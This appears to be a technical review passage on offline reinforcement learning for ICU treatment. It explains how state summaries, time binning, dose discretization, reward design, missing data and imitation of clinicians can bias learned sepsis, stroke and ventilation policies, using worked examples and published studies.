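The *Markov assumption* is that the current state and action contain everything in the past that affects what happens next. In symbols, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, everything earlier) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The g-formula doesn't need this assumption because it conditions on the patient's whole history. An MDP replaces the history with a summary so that a program can pool thousands of steps from different patients. If the summary omits something that affects what happens next, the program will pool patients who should be kept apart.

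In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with the same blood pressure, lactate and organ function, half have received two litres of fluid so far and half have received eight.

| Fluid so far | Given more | Deaths | Given no more | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 litres | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 8 litres | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Not in the state | 100 | 18 (18%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

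Giving more fluid to everyone and giving it to no one both lead to 30% mortality. The best policy gives it only to the first group, which lowers mortality to 25%. But leaving out past fluid makes it appear that more fluid halves mortality. A program given only the bottom row will therefore recommend more fluid for all 200 patients, and will do so again at the next step.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues observed this behaviour using data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Clinicians gave no vasopressor in 84% of hourly steps, while a policy learned with past doses in the state gave none in 40%. When Lu and colleagues removed the past doses, the learned policy gave a vasopressor at every step and fluid at nearly every step, which they call "an obviously harmful strategy". Three earlier sepsis studies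 of the same type had left out treatment history. Including it is clearly necessary, but other things must matter too, because the better of the two policies still gave vasopressors almost four times as often as the clinicians did.

Many researchers now use a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time, to compress the history into a state. Sun and Tang trained theirs to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones. A network can do this well and still discard a detail that influenced the doctor's decision, because the training gives confounders no special weight. Lu and colleagues compared two common network designs, with no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. Switching between them cut the share of steps without a vasopressor from 40% to 23%.

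### How time steps can reverse cause and effect

Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, the interval in the AI Clinician. Researchers usually average the measurements within each step and add up or average the doses. The trouble comes when a measurement and the response to it fall in the same step. Here is an invented patient, with four-hour steps starting at 22:00 and 02:00:

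| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00–02:00 | Mean arterial pressure averages 74, no vasopressor |
| 02:00 | Pressure 72 |
| 03:00 | Pressure 50 |
| 03:10 | Doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.2 µg/kg/min |
| 04:00 | Pressure 68 |
| 05:00 | Pressure 70 |

The four blood pressure readings from 02:00 onwards average 65. If the analyst pairs that average with the dose in the same step, the doctor appears to have started norepinephrine in a patient whose pressure was already on target. Two of the four readings came after the drug was started, so the average includes part of the drug's effect, although the state is supposed to describe the patient before the doctor chose the dose.

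Tang and colleagues addressed this misalignment in *Off by a Beat*, a 2025 workshop paper. The usual remedy, which Sun and Tang adopt, pairs each summary with the treatment in the following step. This keeps the drug's effect out of the state but can create a different error. The norepinephrine started at 03:10 now goes with the average of 74 from the previous step, and the average of 65 becomes the result, so the drug appears to have lowered a normal blood pressure by nine points.

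In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this second error occurs. Among 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions, they looked for pairs of events in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, or a low reading by a decrease. Even with the shifted pairing, over 70% of these pairs fell within one step and so came out in the wrong order, and the share rose with the length of the step. This is unsurprising because the median delay between a high reading and the increase in insulin was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour step about 77% of the time and a four-hour step about 94% of the time.

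Frost and colleagues tested how such data affect a learned policy, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. A trained controller acted as the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the resulting records, both with the original timings and binned into regular steps, and ran the learned policies in the simulator. All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the controller they had learned from, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. An evaluation based on the same binned records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital relying on that evaluation could therefore approve a policy worse than its current care.

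The size of the loss may be different for sepsis. The simulation made decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the simulator has far fewer measurements than an ICU.

For sepsis, Sun and Tang compared the four step sizes on the same patients and tested each learned policy on records cut at every step size. They conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results when combined with a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour policy. The evidence for a difference in value is thin. The clinicians' score was 94.09, the percentage of patients who survived. The 16 policies selected under that approach scored between 91.35 and 97.58, and all but one of their confidence intervals include the clinicians' score.

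Step length also affects how much later rewards count, because Sun and Tang applied a discount factor of 0.99 per step during learning, whatever the step's length. A reward of 100 at the end of an 80-hour stay is then worth about 83 at the start with four-hour steps, but only 45 with one-hour steps. Shorter steps also leave fewer usable patients for evaluation, because a learned policy has more chances to depart from what clinicians did. The effective sample size was 26 to 50 with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps.

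There are two ways to keep measurements and treatments in their true order. Lu and colleagues end a step at the moment of treatment and move later measurements into the next one. For the patient above, an hourly step ending at 03:10 would contain only the reading of 50, which the doctor acted on. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping every decision at its actual time, in a *semi-Markov decision process*. Each transition then has its own duration Δt and is discounted by γ to the power Δt, so the discount over an hour is the same however many decisions it contains. Only one of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed modelled irregular decision times explicitly, and 43 used data resampled to regular steps.

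### Doses, drugs and what a policy can recommend

A policy can only recommend actions on its list. Sun and Tang's vasopressor levels, in µg/kg/min, are zero, below 0.08, 0.08 to 0.20, 0.20 to 0.45, and 0.45 or more, so doses of 0.10 and 0.19 are the same action. All vasopressors share a single scale, so the policy can't recommend adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, and neither of the target trial's two vasopressin rules can be expressed using these actions. With four-hour steps, the highest fluid level is "2 litres or more", so two litres and five litres count as the same treatment. This makes the consistency assumption less plausible, because patients given the same action may have had very different care.

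Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, separated the two drugs. In their design vasopressin is either on or off, while norepinephrine can take any value up to 0.5, or one of 3, 5 or 10 dose bins, or a change from the current dose in steps of 0.05. They trained a policy for each version on patients from eICU and MIMIC-IV who were already receiving norepinephrine. Clinicians gave vasopressin in 38.8% of steps. The table compares versions trained without any added penalty for unfamiliar actions:

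| Norepinephrine choices | Steps with vasopressin recommended | Agreement with clinicians on norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Any dose up to 0.5 | 87.7% | not reported |
| 3 bins | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| 5 bins | 96.3% | 26.4% |
| 10 bins | 92.3% | 13.3% |
| Change of at most 0.1 | 34.6% | 17.9% |
| Change of at most 0.2 | 97.3% | 11.7% |

Letting the norepinephrine dose change by up to 0.2 per step instead of 0.1 raised the share of steps with vasopressin recommended from about a third to nearly all, even though the limit has nothing to do with vasopressin. With changes capped at 0.1, the share also varied from 12.4% to 82.9% depending on the penalty strength, but it did not consistently rise or fall as the penalty grew.

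Agreement on norepinephrine falls partly because finer bins are harder to match. Picking at random among ten bins would agree with clinicians 10% of the time, so 13.3% is close to chance. Zou and colleagues also report that finer bins earned a higher estimated reward. The estimated gain over clinicians was 29.5 points for ten bins and 6.8 for continuous doses. But the records contain little direct evidence about a policy that seldom matches the clinicians' doses.

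Stepwise changes are the most natural for a nurse to carry out. A cap of 0.1 per step prevents sudden jumps, but raising norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.4 then takes at least three steps, which could be too slow for a patient in collapse. None of the versions includes a norepinephrine dose of zero, so none can be used to recommend stopping the drug.

### Rewards for survival and rewards along the way

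A reward for survival alone measures what patients care about most, but the algorithm has to divide one number at the end of a stay among dozens of decisions. The cut-off also matters, because if survival is measured at the end of an 80-hour trajectory, a policy that delays deaths until the fifth day receives the full reward.

Rewards for intermediate measures give the program something to learn from at each step. Zou and colleagues used a detailed version from OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock:

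- 1 point for every step survived, and −20 for death in hospital
- 1 point if lactate falls within six hours
- 1 point if mean arterial pressure, having been below 65, reaches 65 within four hours
- 3 points if the SOFA score falls within six hours
- 1 point if the norepinephrine dose falls within four hours

Some of these points are easy to earn without helping the patient. For example, starting vasopressin can earn the last point by replacing some of the norepinephrine, without improving survival. Death also carries little weight, since it subtracts 20 points and the average trajectory in the test data scored 112. If trajectories end at discharge, then before any bonuses, a patient who dies after 60 hourly steps collects 40 points, while one who recovers and leaves after 24 steps collects 24.

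Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. Their short-term reward was the change, from one step to the next, in a model's predicted odds of death within 30 days. Their long-term reward combined survival time over a year with the SOFA score at the end of the stay. Policies trained with the long-term reward gave high doses of fluid more often and varied more between training runs. Even with the short-term reward, five runs that differed only in their random starting values produced policies that withheld vasopressors in between 27% and 48% of steps. The estimated values of these policies were similar, so the data and the reward together were not enough to single out one policy.

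### Baseline severity in the reward

Another difficulty with a reward based on the final outcome is that most of the outcome may be settled before treatment begins. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined this in a Korean stroke registry with 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after a guideline change in April 2018. The decision was which of six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins to give, first in the acute phase and then at discharge.

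The final reward was based on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, with an extra deduction for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. With this reward, the learned policy appeared better than the physicians by 0.0069 (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014). Rhee then added a penalty for patients whose stroke symptoms worsened markedly within 72 hours, and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This gain also passed a check based on the E-value, which measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to account for a result.

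Both rewards depend heavily on how ill patients were on arrival. A model given only information from before treatment could predict 70% of the variation in the three-month score. Rhee used this model to adjust the final reward, replacing each patient's score with the difference between the actual and the predicted score, and adjusted the early penalty in the same way. The experiment is described as a two-by-two design, with the final reward raw or adjusted and the early penalty raw or adjusted. These are the estimated gains over physicians, including the versions without a penalty:

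| Penalty for early worsening | Raw final reward | Adjusted final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Raw | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Adjusted | none given | +0.0025 |

Adjusting the final reward lowered the estimated gain by 0.0167, from 0.0101 to below zero. Adjusting the early penalty as well raised it to 0.0025, so the initial drop was 218.6% of the net change. This remaining gain was compatible with zero (p = 0.291). The gain also disappeared for outcomes at one year in 35,744 patients, falling from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

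Rhee calls the cause *reward-embedded confounding*. Sicker patients receive different treatment and have worse outcomes, and the value estimate includes part of this difference in outcomes as if treatment had caused it. Two analyses without reinforcement learning also gave little support for a real benefit. One compared predicted outcomes under different treatments, and its apparent effect shrank by 75% after the same adjustment. The other found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes in any treatment comparison.

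The drop is clear, but its cause is less certain than the name suggests. In principle, subtracting a prediction made at admission should not change the comparison between two policies. If a patient's predicted score is 3, the adjustment adds 3/6, or 0.5, to the reward whichever policy the doctors follow, so the difference between the policies stays the same. Something else must have changed the estimate. The model used to estimate values may have failed to separate severity from treatment, which fits Rhee's account. The prediction also used 743 features, while the state had 421, so it may have captured some aspect of severity that the state lacked. Finally, the adjusted reward no longer had separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which could have changed both the learned policy and its score.

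Under any of these explanations, the original result is not good evidence of benefit, because it disappeared after an adjustment that should have been harmless. The estimated gain was small even before the adjustment, at 0.0101, or about 6% of one point on the Rankin scale. The registry left little room for improvement because more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants. It was also a weak test of sequential decision-making, since there were only two steps and 98.3% of the state features barely changed between them. Rhee estimates that the adjustment may have removed up to 27% of any true treatment effect, which would still leave a gain of less than 3% of a point.

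### Missing values

Every feature in a state needs a value at every step, but staff measure lactate only when they think they need to. Lu et al. and Zou et al. fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.2 at 02:00 and nobody repeats the test until 14:00, when it is 1.4. The state contains a lactate of 4.2 for those twelve hours, even though the patient's actual level may have fallen much earlier.

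Carried-forward values can distort the comparison between treatments, because doctors stop both testing and treating patients who are getting better. In the earlier example of vasopressin and lactate, 45% of the 100 untreated patients with high lactate died, compared with 35% of those treated. If the untreated group also included 50 recovering patients whose high lactate readings were out of date, and five of them died, its mortality would fall to 50 of 150, or 33%, and the drug would look slightly harmful. Adding the age of each measurement to the state lets a model distinguish new results from old ones, but it can't recover values that nobody measured.

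Missing outcomes affect the reward directly. Rhee excluded about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average (6.8 on the stroke severity scale, against 4.0 for those included). Rhee's standard reward also included a part based on the change in symptoms after 24 hours, which was missing for about 80% of records. Rhee set that part to zero for those records, which treats a patient nobody reassessed like a patient who earned no reward from that part.

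Missing rewards are hardest to handle when the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same state and treatment, 50 improve (reward 1) and 50 don't (reward 0). Staff record the outcome for 40 of those who improve and 20 of those who don't. The true average reward is 0.50. Averaging only the recorded rewards gives 40/60, or 0.67, and setting the missing ones to zero gives 0.40. Filling the gaps with the average for similar patients also gives 0.67, because that average comes from the same biased records.

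Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's next state to correct this. Say that 80% of patients who improve are in a good state at the next step, compared with 20% of those who don't. They look for two numbers, g for a good next state and b for a bad one, whose average equals the true reward in each group:

- improved: 0.8g + 0.2b = 1
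- not improved: 0.2g + 0.8b = 0

The solution is g = 4/3 and b = −1/3. Of the 40 patients with missing rewards, 10 improved and 30 did not, so on average 14 are in a good next state and 26 in a bad one. Their filled-in rewards add up to 14 × 4/3 − 26 × 1/3 = 10, which is the correct total, and the overall average returns to 0.50. The analyst can work out the 80% and 20% from patients with recorded rewards, provided that, among patients with the same current state, treatment and reward, whether the reward was recorded is unrelated to the next state.

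Wei and colleagues tested the method on 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The reward was the fall in SOFA score over each four-hour step, and they deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards in a way that depended on their size. Their estimates stayed close to those from the complete data. As more rewards were removed, errors grew for methods that ignored the missing rewards, filled them in by regression or reweighted the recorded ones. However, the test favoured the method because the SOFA score was part of the state, so the current and next states together already contained the missing reward. A score from a questionnaire about quality of life after discharge would be much harder to reconstruct from what the hospital recorded next.

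## Imitating clinicians: what it gives and what it misses

Once the records are in the form of states and actions, a researcher can fit a model of what clinicians do in each state. The researcher can use this model as the estimated behaviour policy, a description of current care to compare new policies against. The model can also serve as a cautious policy that recommends what most clinicians already do.

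### Predicting the clinician's next action

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats each time step as a separate example and trains a model to predict the action from the state. The version that *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses picks the policy π that minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over every step of every trajectory. A step adds little to this loss if the model gave a high probability to the treatment that the patient received, and a lot if it gave a low one.

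Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and 70 of them received more fluid. A model that puts the probability of more fluid at 70% has a total loss of 61.1. At 50% the loss is 69.3, and at 90% it is 76.5. The loss is lowest at 70%, so training moves the model towards the frequencies in the records.

The loss doesn't include the outcome, so the best prediction would still be 70% even if all 70 of those patients had died. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) makes the same point about medicine in general, that imitating clinicians is no solution when their medical community doesn't know how to treat a disease.

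The result also depends on what counts as an action. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, modelled the care of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports a failing heart or lungs. The best of their three models was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial data tables, which they recommend as a baseline for clinician behaviour. But their records did not list interventions, so they inferred them from hourly changes. For example, they counted a rise of more than 25 mm Hg in arterial oxygen as a decision to increase it. Three of the four "knobs" they defined this way are measurements of the patient, and only the oxygen concentration is a setting. The data therefore show a recovery in a child's lungs as an action by the clinician, and the model's accuracy comes partly from predicting physiology.

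### How small errors compound

A cloned policy that treats patients will encounter states caused by its own mistakes. If it gives slightly too much fluid at each step, after a day the patient may be carrying litres more than the clinicians' patients usually did, and the training data contain few examples of what to do next.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) offers a simple way to calculate how many steps an imitator's errors spoil. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. When errors are rare, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2, which grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate per step, an 80-hour stay divided into 20 four-hour steps has 2.0 spoiled steps on average, or 10% of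 the stay. Divided into 80 hourly steps, the same stay has 25.3, or 32%, unless errors are correspondingly rarer at hourly steps.

Clinicians often correct an excess of fluid, and a policy trained to imitate them can learn the correction if the records contain enough such cases. The assumption that such a policy never recovers after a mistake is therefore pessimistic for an ICU.

Later theory is also more favourable to imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a bound for experts who always act the same way in a given state. With n trajectories and a set Π of candidate policies, the squared distance between the imitator's trajectories and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the trajectory unless the number of candidates grows with it, as happens when every step has its own rule. The expert's own policy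 must also be among the candidates, and clinicians don't always act the same way in a given state.

In practice, long tasks are still hard to imitate. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) cloned experts that steered simulated robots through mazes. The clone reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps and 71.2% in one that took about 700. It reached 30.8% in a task of more than 1,000 steps, though that task also used a different and more complicated robot. An ICU trajectory of 20 to 80 steps is short by comparison.

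### Why the probabilities have to be right

Errors do not compound when a model only describes current care, because the researcher applies it only to states that occurred. But the model's probabilities still need to be accurate, because many estimates of a new policy's value use them to weight patients. Each patient's weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy, divided by the model's estimate of their probability under the clinicians' policy. Suppose the clinicians' true probability of giving the recorded treatment at one step is 0.50 and the model estimates 0.44. The weight is then too large by a factor of 1.14. If the same error recurs at each of 15 steps, the patient counts 6.8 times as much as they should.

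A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often clinicians gave each treatment. For example, among the steps where it assigns a treatment a 20% probability, clinicians should have given that treatment about 20% of the time. A model can rank the likely treatments well and still be badly calibrated, for instance because it is overconfident.

In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect value estimates. In a simulated 15-step navigation task where they knew the true behaviour policy, an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

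They then compared four models of sepsis treatment, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. One was a *nearest-neighbour* model, which finds the most similar recorded states and counts what clinicians did in them. The table gives the average distance between each model's probabilities and a reference. A distance of 0.2 means a fifth of the model's probability would have to move to other treatments to match the reference.

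| Model | SOFA score 0–4 | SOFA score 5–9 | SOFA score 10–13 | SOFA score 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

All four models did worse for very sick patients than for the mildest cases, and the neural network did worst. But the comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model. Nobody knows the true probabilities for sepsis, so the reference was an average over the nearest neighbours of each state in held-out data.

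In their other, fairer test, they split the patients into two groups, used the records of one group to estimate the average reward in the other, and compared the estimate with the rewards the second group actually received. When the split was random, a method based purely on weights had a mean squared error of 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. When the method also used a model of future rewards, nearest neighbours and the neural network gave almost the same error. Both splits compared policies that were fairly close to each other, so the test doesn't show how either model would perform for a policy far from current practice.

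Sun and Tang followed this advice and used nearest neighbours, choosing the number of neighbours by how well the model ranked treatments. The best setting was the largest they tried, five times the square root of the number of steps, or 1,000 neighbours for 40,000 steps. Using that many neighbours gives smooth probabilities but can average patients whose condition is unusual with patients unlike them. They note that the field has no widely accepted standard for judging an estimated behaviour policy.

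Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a lower error than using the true policy. Suppose doctors decide by coin toss whether to treat each of 100 similar patients, and 60 get the treatment, of whom 48 survive. An analyst wants to estimate how many would survive if everyone were treated. Using the true probability of 0.5, the analyst counts each treated patient twice and gets 96 survivors per hundred. Using the observed proportion of 0.6 instead, the analyst counts each one 1.67 times and gets 80, which matches the 80% survival rate among the treated patients.

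*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting the estimated policy depend on more of the patient's history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones. An analyst with few patients therefore can't simply add more history.

A cruder safeguard is to set a minimum probability for every action. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes 95% of the cloned policy with 5% of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. With 25 actions, each would then have a probability of at least 0.2%, and no single step could multiply a patient's weight by more than 500. The drawback is that the model overstates how often clinicians give very rare treatments.

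### The usual treatment as a policy

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, use a clone to recommend treatments. They fit a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and recommend the most common treatment in each group. A looser version allows the two or three most common treatments, in the proportions clinicians used. Doctors can read the tree to see why it recommends a treatment. In sepsis, the tree also predicted clinicians' choices almost as well as a recurrent neural network did.

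The policies were tested on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, in 50 random splits into training and test data, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give as much information as the weighted sample.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
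| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Whichever of those three had the best average outcome | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment gets the highest score, which is absurd. Its estimate is based on the equivalent of one or two patients who happened to survive, and deep Q-learning's score of 89.3 is no better supported.

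The estimates for the common treatments are based on much more data. On this scale, the clinicians' 71.6 corresponds to 85.8% of patients surviving, and 75.1 corresponds to 87.6%. Across the 50 splits, the middle half of the estimates ran from 73.7 to 76.6 for the three most common treatments and from 70.7 to 72.2 for the clinicians. This is some evidence of a gain, but the splits reuse the same patients, so these ranges understate the uncertainty.

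Such a gain may arise because unusual treatments are mistakes or personal habits, in which case standardising care would help. It could also arise because doctors depart from the usual treatment when a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. Those patients die more often and count for less when a policy of usual treatment is evaluated, so the policy's estimated value rises even if the departures were good decisions. Matsson and colleagues assume that the state contains every confounder, but acknowledge that this may be false.

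### Inferring the goals behind decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make the observed decisions sensible. Suppose a doctor expects a cancer treatment to shrink a tumour by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to worsen side effects by 0.1. With a weight of 0.7 on the tumour and 0.3 on side effects, the weighted benefit is 0.14 and the weighted harm is 0.03, so the doctor treats. If the weights were reversed, the benefit would be 0.06 and the harm 0.07, so the doctor would not treat.

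If we see the doctor treat, we learn only that the weight on the tumour is more than half the weight on the side effects. Seeing more decisions narrows the range, but many sets of weights may still fit. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, ran into this problem. They studied 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients on a ventilator received the sedative propofol. At each ten-minute step, the decision was whether to keep the patient on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to use. The reward had seven parts, such as keeping vital signs in range and taking the patient off the ventilator successfully, and they set out to find the weight of each part.

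A standard algorithm that alternates between guessing the weights and learning the best policy under them failed to converge. They switched to a Bayesian method, which assumes that clinicians choose an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ). Here Q is the total future reward after that action, and α sets how consistently clinicians pick the better one. They compared the result with the policy learned from equal weights and with three policies learned from random weights:

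| Weights | Ventilator decisions matched | Sedation matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, three sets | 34.9% to 45.7% | 39.1% to 54.1% | 14.1% to 23.5% |

The inferred weights were 0.26 for vital signs, 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.02 for having to put the patient back on it, whereas equal weighting gives each part 0.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator. But a difference of 0.4 percentage points in the match is very weak evidence for one set of weights over the other. The ventilator column adds little, because stays in the test data averaged more than 1,000 steps and a rule that never changed the ventilator setting would also match nearly all of those steps. In the published formula, time on the ventilator also enters with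 a plus sign and all weights are positive, so the largest weight rewards staying on the ventilator, though this may be a misprint.

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, define the reward by the predicted effects of treatment, as in the tumour example. For a patient with history h, the reward for action a is

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h],

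where Y(a) is the set of potential outcomes at the next step and w the weights to infer. They first estimate the potential outcomes with a model that adjusts for confounding by the patient's history. They then search for the weights whose best policy leads to outcomes close to those in the records.

In a simulation, an artificial expert with known reward weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects produced 10,000 trajectories. Over ten training runs, the method came closest to these weights of the methods compared, while a version that ignored the patient's history failed to recover them. The learned policy matched 81.8% of the expert's actions and earned an average reward of −2.89, against the expert's −2.72. The test was favourable because the simulated expert had exactly the kind of reward that the method assumes and the data had no hidden confounders.

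Bica and colleagues also applied the method to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who received antibiotics. The policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, against 70.1% to 77.5% for the alternatives. Body temperature got the largest weight and white blood cell count the second largest, which they find consistent with guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count both suggest infection. However, a doctor who gives antibiotics to a feverish patient is mainly trying to cure the infection, so fever may get a large weight because it prompts the treatment, not because lowering it is the goal. Bica and colleagues offer the weights as a description of behaviour, useful for auditing and comparing practice, and don't claim that doctors reason in the way the formula suggests.

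### When clinicians see more than the chart

Imitation can fail completely when clinicians act on something the records lack. Suppose half of 200 patients have a cue that doctors see at the bedside but don't chart. Patients with the cue die unless treated, and the others die if treated. The doctors treat everyone with the cue and no one else, so all 200 survive. A model trained to imitate them from the records learns only that they treat half of all patients, so it treats half at random, and about 100 die.

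| | Patients | Treated by doctors | Deaths | Treated by imitator | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cue absent | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

All the doctors' patients live, but half the imitator's die. Changing the share of patients it treats would not reduce the deaths. Treating everyone would kill the 100 patients without the cue, treating no one would let the 100 with it die, and treating any share in between would also result in 100 deaths.

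An analyst cannot detect the problem from the records. The imitator is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts a 50% probability of treatment and doctors treated 50% of patients. All 100 treated patients and all 100 untreated patients in the records survived, so an analyst who assumes no unmeasured confounding will estimate 100% survival for any policy, including the imitator's.

The chart usually contains some trace of what the doctor saw. Suppose a charted sign agrees with the cue in 90% of patients. Doctors then treat 90% of patients with the sign and 10% of those without it. An imitator that copies these percentages loses 18% of its patients, because it chooses whom to treat at random within each group. An imitator that always gives each group its more common treatment loses only 10%. So choosing the most common treatment can be safer than copying the percentages faithfully, though it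 is still much worse than what the doctors do.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a driving example with the same arithmetic. A drone filming cars from above can't see the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver uses. A program that perfectly reproduces the driver's behaviour, as far as the drone can record it, scores 0.5 on average, while the driver scores 1.

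They also show that cloning works if the imitator sees everything the expert uses and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. More generally, the imitator can do as well as the expert by copying the probabilities P(action | Z), if the observed variables Z account for every link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. If no such set of variables exists, a diagram of causes and effects can't guarantee that imitation will succeed, although the data sometimes still make it possible.

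Hidden influences on treatment are harmless if they don't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose half the doctors always treat and half never do, patients are assigned to them by chance, and the chart doesn't record which doctor was on duty. An imitator that treats half the patients at random will still get the same average result as the doctors.

Adding more measurements to Z can make an imitator worse. In one of Tagor and colleagues' mazes, a compass reading depends on both the wind and the robot's orientation, which only the expert can observe directly. An imitator that uses the compass learns a link between the compass reading and the expert's turns that no longer holds when the wind changes. Methods that ignored the confounding almost never succeeded on the large maze. Two new methods that left out such misleading inputs averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. But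 these two methods need a diagram of what causes what. They also learn by acting in the simulator and comparing the results with the expert's, and a hospital can't let a program practise on patients this way.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that only the expert can see from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. It uses the earlier part of each trajectory as an *instrument*, a source of variation in the present state that is unrelated to the current disturbance. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks. In an ICU, a patient's earlier treatments and responses might carry information about a cue that was never charted, but there is almost no history to use for the first decision after admission.

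## Learning a new treatment policy from fixed records

A program that imitates clinicians can smooth out their unusual decisions, but it can't detect when a common decision is wrong. To do that, a program has to learn from the outcomes as well as the treatments. Offline reinforcement learning does this by estimating which treatment in each state leads to the highest total reward.

### The Bellman equation and fitted Q-iteration

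Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect when a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the best treatment at every later step. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all treatments a′ in the next state, s′, and γ is again the discount factor. So the value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment at the next step. The best policy gives each patient the treatment with the highest Q.

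*Fitted Q-iteration* estimates these values from fixed records. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, credit it to two papers from 2005. It works as follows:

1. Cut every trajectory into transitions, each with a state, a treatment, a reward and a next state.
2. Start with Q = 0 for every state and treatment.
3. Compute a target for each transition: the reward plus γ times the highest current Q in the next state. If the trajectory ends there, the target is just the reward.
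4. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from the state and treatment. Its predictions become the new Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Q stops changing.

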